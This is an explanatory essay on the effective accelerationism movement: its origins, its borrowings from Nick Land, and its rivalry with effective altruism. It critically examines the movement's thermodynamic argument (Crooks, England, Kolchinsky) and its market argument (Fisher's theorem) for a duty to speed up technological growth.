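# Effective accelerationism and the case for rapid technological growth as a moral duty

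## What effective accelerationism is and what it claims

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that wants technological progress to be as fast as possible, above all in artificial intelligence (AI). It began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters expect new technology and free markets to solve problems such as poverty, war and climate change. They oppose most regulation of AI, and many of them want civilisation to use ever more energy and spread beyond Earth. Some also hold that people have a duty to bring all this about sooner. Economists and philosophers outside the movement have examined whether this duty exists more carefully than its founders did, and not all of them accept it.

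### Origins and spread

The founders met in Twitter Spaces, the live audio rooms on what is now X. One of them, who posted as Beff Jezos, said in a March 2023 conversation that they talked there about the meaning of life and bonded over attacking effective altruists, AI safety and anyone else who seemed to want to control other people's lives (diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023). In May 2022 four pseudonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published a newsletter that contains the earliest known reference to e/acc. Jezos later admitted that his own announcement on Twitter was partly a joke, as Nadia Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the doctrine that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which tried to ground the case for growth in thermodynamics.

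Events in AI then gave the group something to oppose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed it at first, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Asparouhova thinks e/acc supporters found it strange and disheartening to see technologists worry about their own work. She says the idea also caught on among people outside AI because, after years of public anger at the technology industry, it let them feel proud of building things again.

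Several well-known investors joined in. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their public profiles. In October 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay that treats slowing AI down as a form of killing. Kevin Roose's New York Times report, republished by DT Next as *The Automation Race*, described a party where the musician Grimes played records to a mostly young, mostly male crowd under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". In December 2023 the Forbes article *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had since founded Extropic, which designs chips for AI.

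The movement has never had a membership list, so nobody can say how large it was, but it has few visible adherents as of late 2026. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, doubts in *What is up with e/acc* that there are many e/accs, and finds it odd that documentary makers treat them as the natural opposition to AI safety. (Verdon has a prominent part in one such film, *The AI Doc*.) A writer on the forum LessWrong, in *The slow death of the accelerationist* (2026), calls the movement "for the most part, dead" and finds little mention of it on Twitter or on popular technology podcasts. However, its main practical demand, faster technological development, has powerful supporters. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) applies the word "accelerationist" to the United States government's AI doctrine and lists Andreessen among the president's science advisers.

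### What it took from Nick Land

The word "accelerationism" is older than e/acc. In 1972, the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked in *Anti-Oedipus* whether the revolutionary course might be to push the movement of the market further instead of withdrawing from it. Nick Land, a British philosopher at the centre of a small collective at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, built his outlook on that question. Land sees capitalism as an autonomous force that is remaking society and overcomes its own limits when it intensifies. In the writings of the Warwick years, this process ends in a technological singularity, when artificial intelligence surpasses and eliminates human beings. In the 2010s, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argued instead for a left-wing accelerationism that would use capitalist technology, including automation, to get beyond capitalism.

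Verdon and his co-founder borrowed directly from Land. A footnote to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits him with the view that capitalism is a form of intelligence, meaning that competing firms find and use resources in ways no planner could work out in advance. The two also adopted the phrase "technocapital singularity" for the point towards which the process tends. They dropped his bleak outlook. Land did not promise that people would gain from the process, whereas e/acc presents it as the greatest good for conscious life, human or machine, and invites engineers to help it along.

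Land has expressed support for the newer movement, but readers of the older tradition tend to be scornful. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a blog post from that tradition, dismisses e/acc as a rebranding of market optimism for the age of AI. The philosopher Vincent Lê, whose essay appears as QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026), distinguishes Land from the technology entrepreneurs who now use his vocabulary. The scorn has some merit. Land was mostly diagnosing where capitalism is heading, and a diagnosis can be right even if the outcome is dreadful. Verdon and his allies recommend the outcome, so they need reasons to think it good, which they cannot get from Land.

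Some neo-Nazis also call themselves accelerationists, but they have only the word in common with e/acc. They are the subject of GNET's *From Active Clubs to 'Acceleration Clubs'* (2026), and they want to hasten the collapse of society through racial violence.

### An answer to effective altruism

The "effective" in the name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide where money and effort do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Typical early causes were malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*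 (Scribner, 2026). AI safety became a major concern later, particularly among "longtermists", who think protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. They most fear existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

Both camps think about the future of civilisation as a whole and expect advanced AI to shape it, but they disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and who should guard against one. Supporters of e/acc generally put the danger close to zero. They add that if they are wrong, many AI systems competing in an open market would contain the danger better than a government could. Not all of them reject safety research. Asparouhova quotes bayeslord insisting that "reliability engineering is valuable work", and she reports that he and Jezos both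 support efforts to align AI with human welfare, provided that fear does not set the pace of development.

In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White criticizes both sides as thin philosophical veneers over the same old impulses of Silicon Valley. That may well be true of many people who put either label in their profiles, but an argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to gain, so her criticism doesn't settle whether faster progress would be good.

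Much of the debate is conducted through nicknames. A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in disaster, or who merely warns that it might. "Decel" is short for decelerationist, and Fortune (2023) describes it as a term for people whom e/acc supporters consider a hindrance to progress, especially those who want to slow AI down for safety. Both words are insults that blur real differences. Someone who wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI and someone who wants companies to test their models before release may both be called decels, though the second may be enthusiastic about nearly every other technology.

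In 2023 two critics, the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for a group of outlooks that *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) lists as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings through technology, and extropians were an earlier, strongly libertarian branch of the same movement. Singularitarians expect runaway machine intelligence, cosmists look to a future in space, and rationalists are an internet community devoted to clearer reasoning. Torres and Gebru argue that these outlooks overlap and grew from common assumptions. In Torres's view, e/acc is an extension of them and is therefore related to effective altruism, which it mocks.

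Some first-hand evidence supports this classification. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a supporter who took part in the old extropian mailing lists remarks that e/acc is about everything those lists discussed, from nanotechnology to mind uploading. Verdon and bayeslord, however, contrast their view with transhumanism because they feel no particular loyalty to biological life. The classification is useful as intellectual history but less useful as a criticism, since people who start from the same assumptions can still reach opposite conclusions about whether to speed up AI.

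### The three claims

The slogans of effective accelerationism rest on three claims, and supporters often move from one to the next without saying so. "Growth" here means a sustained rise in output per person, which in the long run comes from new technology.

1. Growth has been good.
2. Faster growth would be better.
3. We are obliged to speed growth up, and slowing it wrongs people.

Suppose a woman is driving three friends to the coast, and after two hours they agree that the journey has gone well. This doesn't show that she should drive faster, as one of them concludes, because the journey went well at the speed she was driving and there may be ice ahead. To know whether going faster would be better, the friends need to know something about the road ahead and what they would do with the extra half hour. Even if the road is clear and arriving early would be pleasant, it doesn't follow that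 she must speed up, or that a nervous passenger who asks her to slow down has wronged anybody.

Many e/acc writers think humanity is in something like the position of a dying patient in an ambulance, where delay may cost a life and anyone who causes it for no good reason wrongs the patient. In the LessWrong discussion of Grace's post *What is up with e/acc*, a commenter explains that most supporters see people who want to slow or ban AI as similar to people who would have banned penicillin. Verdon's speaker biography on Deep Tech Week's *Beff Jezos* page refers to an "ethical imperative" rooted in thermodynamics. Critics also see this attitude outside e/acc. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes a belief, now common in the technology industry, that superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field) will solve all of humanity's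 problems, which makes building it quickly a moral imperative.

Each claim therefore needs a different kind of support. Historians and economists can test whether growth has been good by looking at incomes, health and lifespans, and subtracting harms such as pollution. To show that faster growth would be better, someone has to compare two futures, one of which will never happen. A writer in Mother Jones challenges the claim about faster growth by arguing that societies already have working remedies for maternal mortality, homelessness and many other problems, but decline to pay for them. Where money or political will is missing, faster invention may change little. The objection is weaker against diseases that nobody yet knows how to cure, which are the cases accelerationists like best.

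The case for a duty to accelerate technological growth needs moral premises as well as facts. It has to establish to whom we owe the faster growth, how much people must give up for it, and how much danger we may impose on others to achieve it, since even an urgent duty does not justify every risk.

### Some ideas the arguments rely on

How fast she should go depends on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the ambulance carries two crew members and a patient, who has an 80% chance of surviving at normal speed and an 84% chance if the driver hurries. At normal speed the expected number of survivors is 2 + 0.80 = 2.80. If hurrying brings a 1% risk of a crash that kills all three, the figure becomes 0.99 × 2.84, or about 2.81, and she should hurry. A 2% risk reverses the answer, because 0.98 × 2.84 is only about 2.78. According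 to the commenter who compared AI to penicillin, e/acc supporters reason the same way. They consider a rogue AI so unlikely that the expected deaths are tiny beside the expected lives saved, so their conclusion depends on that probability.

The timing of the benefits also matters. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which future benefits are given less weight than present ones. At a rate *r*, a benefit *B* that comes in *t* years is worth *B*/(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> today. A benefit of 100 that arrives in fifty years is worth about 61 now at a rate of 1%, but only about 9 at 5%. At 5%, saving one life today outweighs saving some 39 billion lives in five hundred years. A high rate shrinks the loss of the distant future that extinction would cause, which favours speed. A low rate gives that loss more weight, but it also makes a small, lasting increase in the growth rate look enormously valuable,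 so people who care about the far future can end up on either side.

The balance between haste and caution depends partly on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now, or who will exist whatever we do, matter. The loss from human extinction, though terrible, would then be limited to the roughly eight billion people it killed. On an impersonal view, lives that exist only if we act in a certain way also have value, so extinction would destroy the value of every later generation too. Someone who is ill today may die because slower progress delays a cure, and that death matters relatively more if it isn't weighed against trillions of possible future lives. Verdon seems to take the impersonal view. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports that he thinks a world with less consciousness has less value than one with more. Anyone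 who believes that has a strong reason to fear human extinction, unless conscious machines would replace us.

The last idea is the is-ought gap, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume in the eighteenth century. Facts alone cannot establish what ought to be; at least one premise has to be about value. A reader of Verdon and bayeslord's notes answered their wish to follow the "will of the universe" with a story. A doctor could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because the universe wills that her body return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil, and he spends the appointment explaining how this works. Even if his chemistry is correct, it gives him no reason to let her die. According to a commenter in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, supporters tend to answer this objection by saying that resisting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But that is another factual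 claim, so it cannot establish a duty either. If it were true, the supposed duty would also be unnecessary, since nobody needs to be urged towards a future that will arrive regardless.

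## The 2022 founding notes: an argument from thermodynamics

Verdon and bayeslord wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* as a list of bullet points and described them as quickly put together. The list begins with the origin of life and ends with advice to speed up civilisation. With the bullets about markets set aside, the argument runs as follows:

1. Life began through dissipative adaptation, a process in which matter rearranges itself so as to draw more energy from its surroundings.
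2. For the same reason, futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy are exponentially more probable.
3. Intelligence does this faster than evolution, and civilisations do it on a larger scale than single organisms.
4. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations.
5. We should follow this "will of the universe".
6. So we should speed up the growth of civilisation and intelligence.

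Free energy is energy that can do useful work, such as the chemical energy in petrol. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of atoms would look the same from outside. When petrol burns, its energy ends up as the random jostling of molecules, which can happen in far more ways, so entropy rises and less free energy is left. Physicists call this dissipation. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a system and its surroundings does not fall, on average.

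Verdon and bayeslord refer readers to Jeremy England for the physics. England published the relevant papers while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his results are narrower than the claims in the notes.

### The Crooks relation

England built on a result that Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. Suppose a steel ball drops into a tray of sand. Its energy becomes heat, spread over countless grains. In a film of the fall played backwards, the grains would all push together at the right moment and throw the ball into the air. The laws of mechanics allow this, but it is so improbable that nobody has ever seen it. Crooks worked out how improbable such reversals are:

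*P*(forward) / *P*(reverse) = e<sup>*Q*/*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*</sup>

Here *P*(forward) is the probability of a particular sequence of events and *P*(reverse) is the probability of the same sequence running backwards. *Q* is the heat released into the surroundings, *T* is their absolute temperature, and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If a molecule releases heat equal to ten times *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*, the forward sequence is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse. At twenty times *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*, it is about 485 million times as likely.

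The relation compares a process with its reversal and does not by itself rank different processes. A ball that falls two metres releases more heat than a ball that falls one metre, and is even less likely to leap back up. But this is no reason to expect more two-metre falls than one-metre falls. Verdon and bayeslord need such a ranking, because they claim that futures with more dissipation are more probable.

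### England's bound on replication

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied this reasoning to things that copy themselves, such as molecules and bacteria. Suppose each one has a chance *g* per unit of time of making a copy, and each new copy has a chance δ per unit of time of turning back into exactly the ingredients it came from. In a short interval d*t*, the probability that one replicator becomes two is *g* d*t*, and the probability that the new copy reverts is δ d*t*. The interval cancels out, so copying is *g*/δ times as likely as its reversal. By averaging over all the microscopic ways in which copying can happen, England obtained a lower limit:

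Δ*s*<sub>tot</sub> ≥ ln(*g*/δ)

The left side is the total entropy, in units of *k*<sub>B</sub>, that making one copy produces in the replicator and its surroundings. The right side is the natural logarithm of the growth rate divided by the decay rate. Something that multiplies quickly and rarely falls apart has a high ratio, so the minimum entropy produced per copy is also high.

England applied this to a strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, that Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce had evolved in the laboratory to copy itself. The strand took about an hour to double in number. Each copying step forms one new chemical bond, and England used four years as the half-life of such a bond in water. Four years is about 35,000 hours, so *g*/δ is about 35,000 and its logarithm is about 10.5. He assumed that the internal entropy of the molecules hardly changes, in which case nearly all the entropy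 must leave as heat. Multiplying 10.5 by the gas constant and the temperature, which together come to 0.59 kilocalories per mole at 25 °C, gives a minimum of about 6.2 kilocalories per mole of copies (about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> of them), though England gives it as 7. The reaction releases about 10, so the molecule appears to work fairly close to the limit.

DNA is much more durable, and England used a half-life of 30 million years for it. The same calculation gives a minimum of 16 kilocalories, which is more than the reaction can supply, so a strand of DNA could not copy itself this way once an hour.

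### A minimum cost

England's formula also gives the maximum growth rate for a given release of heat. If a replicator releases 10 kilocalories per mole and its bonds last four years, the formula allows it to double about every six seconds. The RNA takes an hour, which is 600 times slower. A replicator has to release at least the minimum heat, but releasing more does not make it copy itself faster. England makes the same point about *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Under his bound, it could grow much faster while giving off the same heat, and its speed is probably limited by the machinery it uses to build proteins.

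Faster growth also adds little to the minimum entropy a replicator must produce per copy. This minimum depends on the logarithm of the growth rate, so doubling the rate adds only ln 2, or about 0.7. For the RNA, this corresponds to about 0.4 kilocalories per mole.

Some of what England wrote supports the notes. If two replicators are equally durable and equally organised, the one that gives off more heat has the higher maximum growth rate. He concluded that a replicator's maximum fitness depends on how well it exploits the energy sources around it. However, a replicator can also raise its maximum growth rate by being simpler or by falling apart more easily. RNA can outgrow DNA with the same energy because it is more fragile. An accelerationist who wants to learn from replicators has to explain why we should imitate their high energy use but not their fragility.

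### What other physicists made of the bound

The mathematical physicist David Ruelle rederived England's general relation from different assumptions. In *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), he judged that the relation rests on serious physical ideas but that England's biological discussion deserved further scrutiny. He also remarked that the bacteria in the calculation may be living or dead, because the result does not depend on any subtle difference in entropy between them. A formula that applies equally well to dead bacteria is unlikely to explain what is valuable about life. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) presents England's generalised second law as an interesting idea but notes that some people consider it unnecessary, since the traditional method of tracking entropy flows in and out of an open system is already sufficient.

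The most damaging criticism comes from Kolchinsky (2024), who accepts the general physics in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* but argues that England misapplied it to growing populations. In England's derivation, decay has to be the exact reverse of copying. Suppose a molecule X helps turn an ingredient A into a second X. In the exact reverse, two X molecules meet and one turns back into A. The frequency of such meetings grows with the square of the population, so they do not give each molecule the fixed decay rate that England's equations assume.

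A lone X might also turn back into A unaided. But thermodynamics ties this decay to its reverse, in which A turns into X unaided. If X disappears mainly through unaided decay, it must also appear mainly through unaided formation, and then it is not really copying itself. Kolchinsky concludes that no replicator can grow at a fixed rate per head while decaying into its original ingredients at a fixed rate per head.

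Real replicators usually break down into something other than what they were made from. England's half-life for RNA measures how fast water breaks the bond, which produces a different molecule from the one used in copying. The true reverse of copying uses up pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying. With plenty of pyrophosphate present, chemists have seen this reaction remove about one unit of RNA a minute, compared with England's half-life of four years. If we replace four years with one minute in his formula, the decay rate exceeds the growth rate, and the formula no longer sets a minimum on the heat that copying must release.

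The bacterium illustrates the same problem. *E. coli* cells die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, for which the formula gives a minimum entropy production of 7.6 per division. The cell produces about 330 billion. Kolchinsky says that a limit so far below the real figure has no biological or physical meaning. England had found a much closer match, with the bacterium giving off less than six times the minimum heat, because he used the chance that all the protein bonds in a cell would break within one generation, which nobody has ever observed. His estimate also changed between drafts. England's *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012) put the bacterium within three times the limit.

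Kolchinsky's objection seems correct, and if so, the bound is not a general law about how fast living things can grow. Even if he were wrong, the notes' argument would still have a problem, because a minimum amount of energy that copying must dissipate does not show that copies that dissipate more are more likely to arise.

### From driven matter to a cosmic preference

Dissipative adaptation, which England proposed in 2015, comes closer to what Verdon and bayeslord need. Suppose an outside source of energy, such as light or an electric field, keeps pushing on a collection of particles. Most of their rearrangements are easy to undo. Occasionally, though, the particles fall into a shape that absorbs an unusual amount of energy, which carries them over a barrier into a new arrangement. If that energy then escapes as heat, it can't carry them back. As these changes accumulate, the particles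 may come to look adapted to the energy source. In one of England's examples, 40 metal beads in oil under a high voltage gathered into branching patterns that dissipated energy faster than the original jumble.

Here England does compare different outcomes, but three things affect which is more likely: how much energy each final arrangement contains, how easily the particles can reach it, and how much energy they absorbed on the way. The advantage of absorbing more energy is clear only when the first two are equal. England presented the general tendency as a hypothesis that experimenters would have to test in particular systems. In the LessWrong discussion *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a mathematics student quotes his warning that it should seem "too simple an idea to be true". England also acknowledged that dissipation need not keep rising. Sound that makes a wine glass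 ring can also shatter it, and the shards absorb sound less well than the glass did. Close to equilibrium, a system may even settle into the state that produces the least entropy.

Verdon and bayeslord drop all these conditions when they write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures with more energy capture. They extend claims about particular collections of particles, under particular sources of energy, to the future of everything. Even a general tendency towards dissipation would not obviously favour civilisations. People use energy equal to about one part in nine thousand of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and bare rock turns sunlight into heat without civilisation.

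The claims about intelligence have even less to do with England's work. Humans do use their intelligence to capture far more energy than other animals, but Verdon and bayeslord also propose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. England's equations refer to neither intelligence nor consciousness. Nautilus' *How do you say life in physics* (2016), a profile of England, reports that he avoids the words "consciousness" and "information" because he finds them too loaded.

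The physics therefore supports the modest claim that a steady supply of energy can sometimes organise matter into forms that absorb that energy well. Life may have begun this way.

### Following the will of the universe

The notes give no reason why people should bring about the outcomes that physics makes more likely, so the is-ought gap would remain even if the physics were as strong as Verdon and bayeslord believe. The phrase "will of the universe" hides the gap by presenting a probability as if it were a will that people could obey.

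It is also unclear what following the universe would involve. Every physically possible act increases total entropy or leaves it unchanged, on average. This is true of building a data centre and of debating whether to build one. If "following" only means obeying the second law, people who want to pause AI follow the universe as much as anyone else does. If it means producing as much entropy as possible, the best policy might be to burn every forest and oilfield, which no e/acc supporter recommends.

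Verdon and bayeslord avoid this conclusion by changing the goal partway through. They say the universe favours matter that converts free energy into "more entropy", but when they describe what people should pursue, civilisations convert it into "utility". All the moral appeal comes from the word "utility", which suggests usefulness or satisfaction, but the physics concerns entropy, and they never show that the two rise together.

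### If acceleration is inevitable

Verdon was still making the thermodynamic argument in 2026. When he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, on the a16z crypto show in March, thermodynamics and first principles were the first topic after the opening. In a July interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu, he called progress inevitable, tied it to the generalised second law, and said nobody has the power to stop it.

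A good reply to the objection that an inevitable future needs no advocates goes back to the ancient Stoics. Their opponents argued that if a sick man was fated to recover, he had no need to call a doctor. The Stoic Chrysippus answered that the man might be fated to recover *by* calling one. In the same way, technological progress may be inevitable only because engineers will work hard on it and people like Verdon will encourage them.

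This means the movement isn't absurd, but it doesn't establish a duty. The man calls the doctor because he wants to get well. If he were fated to catch cold by going out in the rain, he would not be obliged to go out.

The reply also does not address speed. Hsu's interview contains a more cautious version of the claim, in which things get better "on a sufficient timescale", with fluctuations along the way. On the timescale of the universe, a thirty-year pause is a very small fluctuation. Someone who thinks it would be terrible must be thinking of the people who would live and die during it, and those people matter for reasons unrelated to thermodynamics.

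Verdon's other remarks suggest that he doesn't think the future is settled. He told Hsu that people obsessed with AI catastrophe make it more likely. He calls this "hyperstition", a word from Land's circle for self-fulfilling beliefs. He also warned against "killing AI in the womb", which would be impossible if nobody could stop progress. If beliefs and policies can lead to a disaster or stop a technology, the outcome depends partly on what people choose, and they need some other way to decide which outcome is better.

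### Energy and welfare

Supporters of e/acc often measure progress on the Kardashev scale, named after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the power they use. In the version now in common use, a Type I civilisation uses about as much energy as is available on its planet. Type II uses the whole output of its star, and Type III that of its galaxy. Carl Sagan turned these types into a continuous scale:

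*K* = (log<sub>10</sub> *P* − 6) / 10

*P* is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, which gives a score of about 0.73. To reach Type I we would need 10<sup>16</sup> watts, or 500 times as much. If energy use grew by 2% a year, this would take a little over three centuries.

This ambition has some appeal, because a civilisation with more energy has more options. People who lack electricity are usually much better off when they get it, and many things that would improve life, such as desalinating seawater and travelling in space, take a lot of power.

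But energy use counts what goes in, whereas welfare depends on what people get out of it. Consider a woman who replaces the old filament bulbs in her house with LEDs. She gets the same light for about a sixth of the electricity and saves money. By the Kardashev measure, she has set civilisation back slightly. Her neighbour, who leaves his oven on all night by mistake, has moved it forward. Whole countries can also get richer while using less energy. Americans now use less energy per person than they did in the late 1970s, although their average real income has roughly doubled. (Some of the energy that goes into the goods they buy is now burned abroad.)

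Verdon answers that welfare is too vague to aim at. He told Hsu that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics, and that free-energy capture is a much better measure of civilisation's progress because it follows from the equations. Joules are easier to count than happiness, but a quantity isn't worth maximising just because it is easy to measure. A hospital can measure precisely how much hot water it uses, but a sensible manager would judge the hospital by whether its patients get better.

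Verdon also relies on the idea of suffering. In the same interview, he says that we should avoid "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future, and that he opposes the doomers partly because he thinks their policies would cause a lot of it. These are decent reasons, but they depend on the kind of value that he says physics cannot capture. The same concern for suffering that counts against a pause must also count against reckless acceleration.

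### Survival as the missing premise

Verdon has a better argument, and it doesn't require anyone to obey the universe. He told Hsu that he is trying to "maximize the coherence time of civilization". Physicists use "coherence time" for how long a system, such as a light wave or a quantum state, keeps its order, and he means how long civilisation lasts. The argument then becomes:

1. We want civilisation to survive.
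2. A civilisation that stops growing and adapting will eventually perish.
3. So we should keep growing and adapting.

This argument crosses the is-ought gap by openly including a premise about value, one that nearly everyone accepts. We need the physics and biology only to work out how to get what we already want. The claim about stagnation is also plausible. Asteroids, pandemics and the slow brightening of the sun will threaten any civilisation that stays as it is, and better technology can help with all of them.

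But lasting and growing fast are different aims. A bacterial spore, the dormant form of some bacteria, can last for centuries while using almost no energy. England described how bacteria that grow rapidly in a closed container eventually overgrow it, starve and disintegrate. Similarly, a man snowed in at a mountain hut with a fixed pile of firewood will last longest if he burns just enough to stay warm, rather than turning the wood into heat as quickly as possible.

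Verdon and bayeslord would answer that he should go out and find more wood. They point out that most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and want civilisation to spread there. This reply has some force because stars burn out whether or not anybody uses their light. It gives us a reason to collect energy, and perhaps to start early, but not to dissipate it quickly once we have it. A civilisation that cared only about lasting would probably use its energy very sparingly.

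Wanting civilisation to last can also be a reason for caution. If a new technology carried a real chance of wiping us out, it would matter whether a delay would reduce the danger. That depends on the technology and the alternatives, and we can't deduce it from a general law of thermodynamics.

To connect survival with energy use, Verdon cites the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who models living things as systems that persist by predicting their surroundings. In Friston's theory, free energy is a statistical measure of how badly a creature's expectations fit what it senses, and creatures survive by keeping it low. This is different from the free energy in petrol, and the two share a name because the mathematics is similar. Verdon claims only that persistence and fuel consumption are correlated. This is often true of animals and economies, but the spore is an exception.

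It is also unclear what is supposed to survive. Verdon told Hsu that anything that stays the same gradually loses fitness, and that anything that changes quickly loses its connection with what it was. Neither prospect troubles him, and he would count non-biological successors as a continuation of civilisation. Someone who wants her grandchildren, or her country's language and customs, to survive may not regard their replacement as a success, however long the replacement lasts.

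Verdon's other defence of growth is that it measures fitness. On this view, groups that grow will replace groups that don't, so it hardly matters whether growth is good in some deeper sense. That prediction may often be right, but it doesn't show that growth is good. Fitness in biology means success at reproducing, and the influenza virus, which we vaccinate people against, is extremely fit in that sense.

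A more careful supporter could say that we need growth to protect whatever else we value. A peaceful country that cares about music and long holidays may lose both if an aggressive neighbour becomes much richer and better armed. This is a serious argument for not falling too far behind, but it depends on what rivals are likely to do. The peaceful country could slow down if its rivals were willing to slow down with it.

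## The 2022 founding notes: an argument from competition and markets

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also contains an argument about who should steer a civilisation, which could be sound even if the thermodynamics is wrong. Verdon and bayeslord think that nobody should steer, because competition finds better paths than any planner can:

1. Officials who regulate an economy rely on crude models, which capture only the simplest consequences of a new rule.
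2. Better information would not save them, because society is chaotic and too complicated for any model that a human being could understand.
3. A society improves by trying many things and keeping what works, so it adapts faster when it has more variety.
4. Regulators tend to reduce variety, because uniform things are easier to control.
5. So heavy regulation slows improvement, and in the long run a free society will overtake a controlled one.

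The notes also argue that central control is fragile because a few corrupt people at the top can ruin the whole system and information degrades on its way up. When a new technology appears, they advise letting the free market determine its uses.

History gives some support to this argument. East Germany's state-owned car industry built the Trabant 601 from the 1960s until 1990 with few changes, while West German firms, which had to compete for customers, kept releasing new models. But Verdon and bayeslord want a general law connecting variety with improvement, and they take it from biology.

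### Fisher's theorem

The British geneticist Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. The fitness of a type of organism is the average number of offspring it leaves. The theorem gives the rise in a population's mean fitness that natural selection causes in one generation:

gain in mean fitness = *V*<sub>A</sub> / *w̄*

Here *w̄* is the mean fitness. *V*<sub>A</sub> is the additive genetic variance in fitness, which measures how much organisms differ in fitness because of genes whose effects they reliably pass on. (Fisher himself thought in terms of continuous growth rates. For these the gain equals the variance, with no division, as *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) explains.)

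Suppose half the bacteria in a dish have a fitness of 1.0 and the other half 1.2. The mean is 1.1 and each type is 0.1 away from it, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Mean fitness should therefore rise by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. Counting descendants gives the same answer. A hundred bacteria of each type leave 100 and 120 descendants, so the fitter type now makes up 54.5% of the population, and the mean has risen to about 1.109.

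If all the bacteria were alike, selection could not favor some over others. Verdon and bayeslord want society to preserve its variety for this reason.

But a population can also gain variety by getting worse. If the weaker type had a fitness of only 0.6, the variance would be 0.09, and the mean would rise from 0.9 to 1.0 in one generation. This gain is eleven times the earlier one, yet the population is still behind the first, and both will end up at 1.2 when the fitter type has taken over. Similarly, a law against dangerous lifts reduces the variety of lifts. It may even slow the average lift's improvement, because the worst ones are no longer there to be replaced.

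The theorem also applies only to differences that organisms pass on. If a restaurant thrives because the council happened to build a station next door, other restaurants can't copy its success, so the difference in profits leads to no improvement.

### What the theorem leaves out

Many biologists once read Fisher as claiming that mean fitness always rises, and they rejected the theorem when simple models showed that it can fall. In 1972 George Price showed that Fisher had been right about something narrower. The theorem describes only the part of the change that comes from natural selection. Lively and Wade (2022), in *Host–parasite coevolution*, write the total change as:

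Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*w*)/*w̄*

The first term is Fisher's. The second is the average change in the types' own fitness as their surroundings change, weighted by how many offspring each type leaves. Those surroundings include other organisms, so selection can make the surroundings worse.

Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, describes a population in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours but make life harder for everybody. Suppose the fitter bacteria in the original dish get their advantage by grabbing food wastefully, and each percentage point they add to their share of the population lowers every bacterium's fitness by 0.004. In one generation, selection raises mean fitness by 0.009, as before. But the wasteful type's share grows by about 4.5 points, which lowers everyone's fitness by 0.018, so the mean falls from 1.1 to about 1.091. Once the wasteful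 type has taken over completely, the mean is 1.0, rather than the 1.2 it would have been without that harm.

Fisher expected rivals to have this kind of effect, writing that as each organism improves, "so will its enemies and competitors increase in fitness". *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) describes his view as an approximate conservation law, in which a worsening environment, mostly due to stronger competitors, usually cancels the gains from selection.

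The surroundings can get worse or better. When Lively and Wade simulated hosts and parasites over 200 generations, each side at times lost more from the other's evolution than it gained from its own. When they turned the parasite into a partner that helped its host, each side's evolution benefited the other. Markets contain both kinds of relationship. Two soft-drink companies that double their advertising to take each other's customers may both end up poorer, whereas a better phone helps the people who write apps for it. We can't tell from the amount of variety in a market which kind of relationship it contains.

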